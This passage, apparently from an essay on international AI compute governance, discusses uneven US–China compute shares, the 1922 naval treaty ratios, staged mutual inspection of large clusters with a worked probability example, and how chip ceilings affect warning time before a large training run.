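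The United States and China are much less evenly matched. If the United States has 75% of the world's AI compute and China 15%, a common ceiling at China's current level would require the United States to give up four fifths of its capacity and China none. China would probably reject equal percentage cuts, because they would preserve the American lead of five to one. The naval treaty of 1922 settled a similar dispute by allowing Britain, the United States and Japan battleships in a ratio of 5:5:3. Japan came to resent its share and withdrew at the end of 1936.

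The states could also act in small, simultaneous steps, which would avoid the dispute over sequence that troubled the Baruch Plan. Each might put a tenth of its large clusters under inspection, wait six months and then add another tenth. In the example, this cuts both the gain from sharing and the loss from being cheated to a tenth, so the limit of one third stays the same, but each step gives the states evidence about each other. Suppose A thinks there is a 40% chance that B is a cheater, and that a cheating B would complete any given step properly only half the time. If B completes the first step properly, A's suspicion falls to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.6), or 25%, which is below the limit, so A can go on. The first step is a slightly bad bet on its own, but A risks little on it. A patient cheater could still complete every early step properly and keep its hidden cluster for later.

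Either state could still expel the inspectors and use its facility for whatever it wanted. A lower ceiling on chips would give the other state more warning, because a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about a month on 100,000 H100-class chips but more than nine months on 10,000. However, a ceiling of 10,000 would be too small for the service with 100 million users described earlier. The two governments would have to accept a shorter warning, or run such services on small, separate groups of chips and let the inspectors check that nobody had connected them.
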